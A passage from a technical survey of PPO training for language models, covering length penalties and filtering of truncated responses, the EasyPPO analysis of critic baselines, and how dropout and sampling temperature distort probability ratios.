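Shorter responses receive no penalty. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, still well above the −1 for a short wrong answer. Adding this penalty when filtering and the higher clip limit were already in use raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. *ReSPO* (2026) still used a penalty of this kind, starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching −1 at 8,192.

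Other tests of filtering were less favorable. He and colleagues trained Skywork-OR1 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first truncated roughly 40% of responses. Penalizing these responses with negative advantages made the model use tokens more efficiently and didn't prevent it from improving later with longer limits, so the team kept the penalty. *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither of DAPO's remedies helped a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and that filtering produced the longest responses.

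#### Why filtering can increase truncation

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, explain how filtering can backfire when PPO has a critic. Let $C$ be the event that a response finishes, and treat the whole response as one action with baseline $V$. If the policy trains only on finished responses, its average gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - V\right) \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(C).$$

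The first term improves the finished responses, and the second changes how often responses finish. Suppose half of all responses finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest get 0. A critic trained only on finished responses predicts 0.6, which makes the second term zero, so training does not directly encourage finishing. A critic trained on every response predicts 0.3, and the second term then favors finishing.

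The researchers compared three options on open-ended programming problems, using a 9-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Truncated responses used to train the policy | Truncated responses used to train the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reward collapses repeatedly |
| No | No | Nearly all responses become truncated |
| No | Yes | Highest overall reward, with one sharp drop |

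When neither network trained on truncated responses, few responses finished, but the average reward of those that did kept rising, so that average alone would have made the run look successful. The complete EasyPPO method also reduces how much prompts with very noisy rewards affect the critic. It improved on PPO's best validation scores by 2% to 15% across three tasks, with one run per task.

### Dropout and sampling temperature

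Text generation also required precautions that were not part of the control recipe. ICLR Blog Track recommends checking that every probability ratio is 1 at the first update, because any other value means the program has not reproduced the probabilities used to collect the data. The small control networks in Baselines have no dropout, so they pass this check easily.

Language models often use dropout, which has to be off during PPO training. Ziegler and colleagues turned it off even though a rate of 0.1 had worked best for their supervised baselines. If dropout changed a token's probability from 20% to 25% between two passes, the ratio would be 1.25, which is outside PPO's usual limit.

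The sampling temperature $T$ can cause a similar mismatch. Text generators often divide the logits by a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for their style tasks and made the division part of the policy, so that sampling and training used the same distribution.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.7 gives probabilities of 81% and 19%, and without the division they are 73% and 27%. If the program records the sampling probabilities but leaves out the temperature during training, the less likely token starts with a ratio of 1.39. Leaving it out of both calculations makes the starting ratio 1, but the KL penalty then applies to a policy other than the one that generated the text. In an informal test without the division, Hugging Face found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and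 performance got worse.
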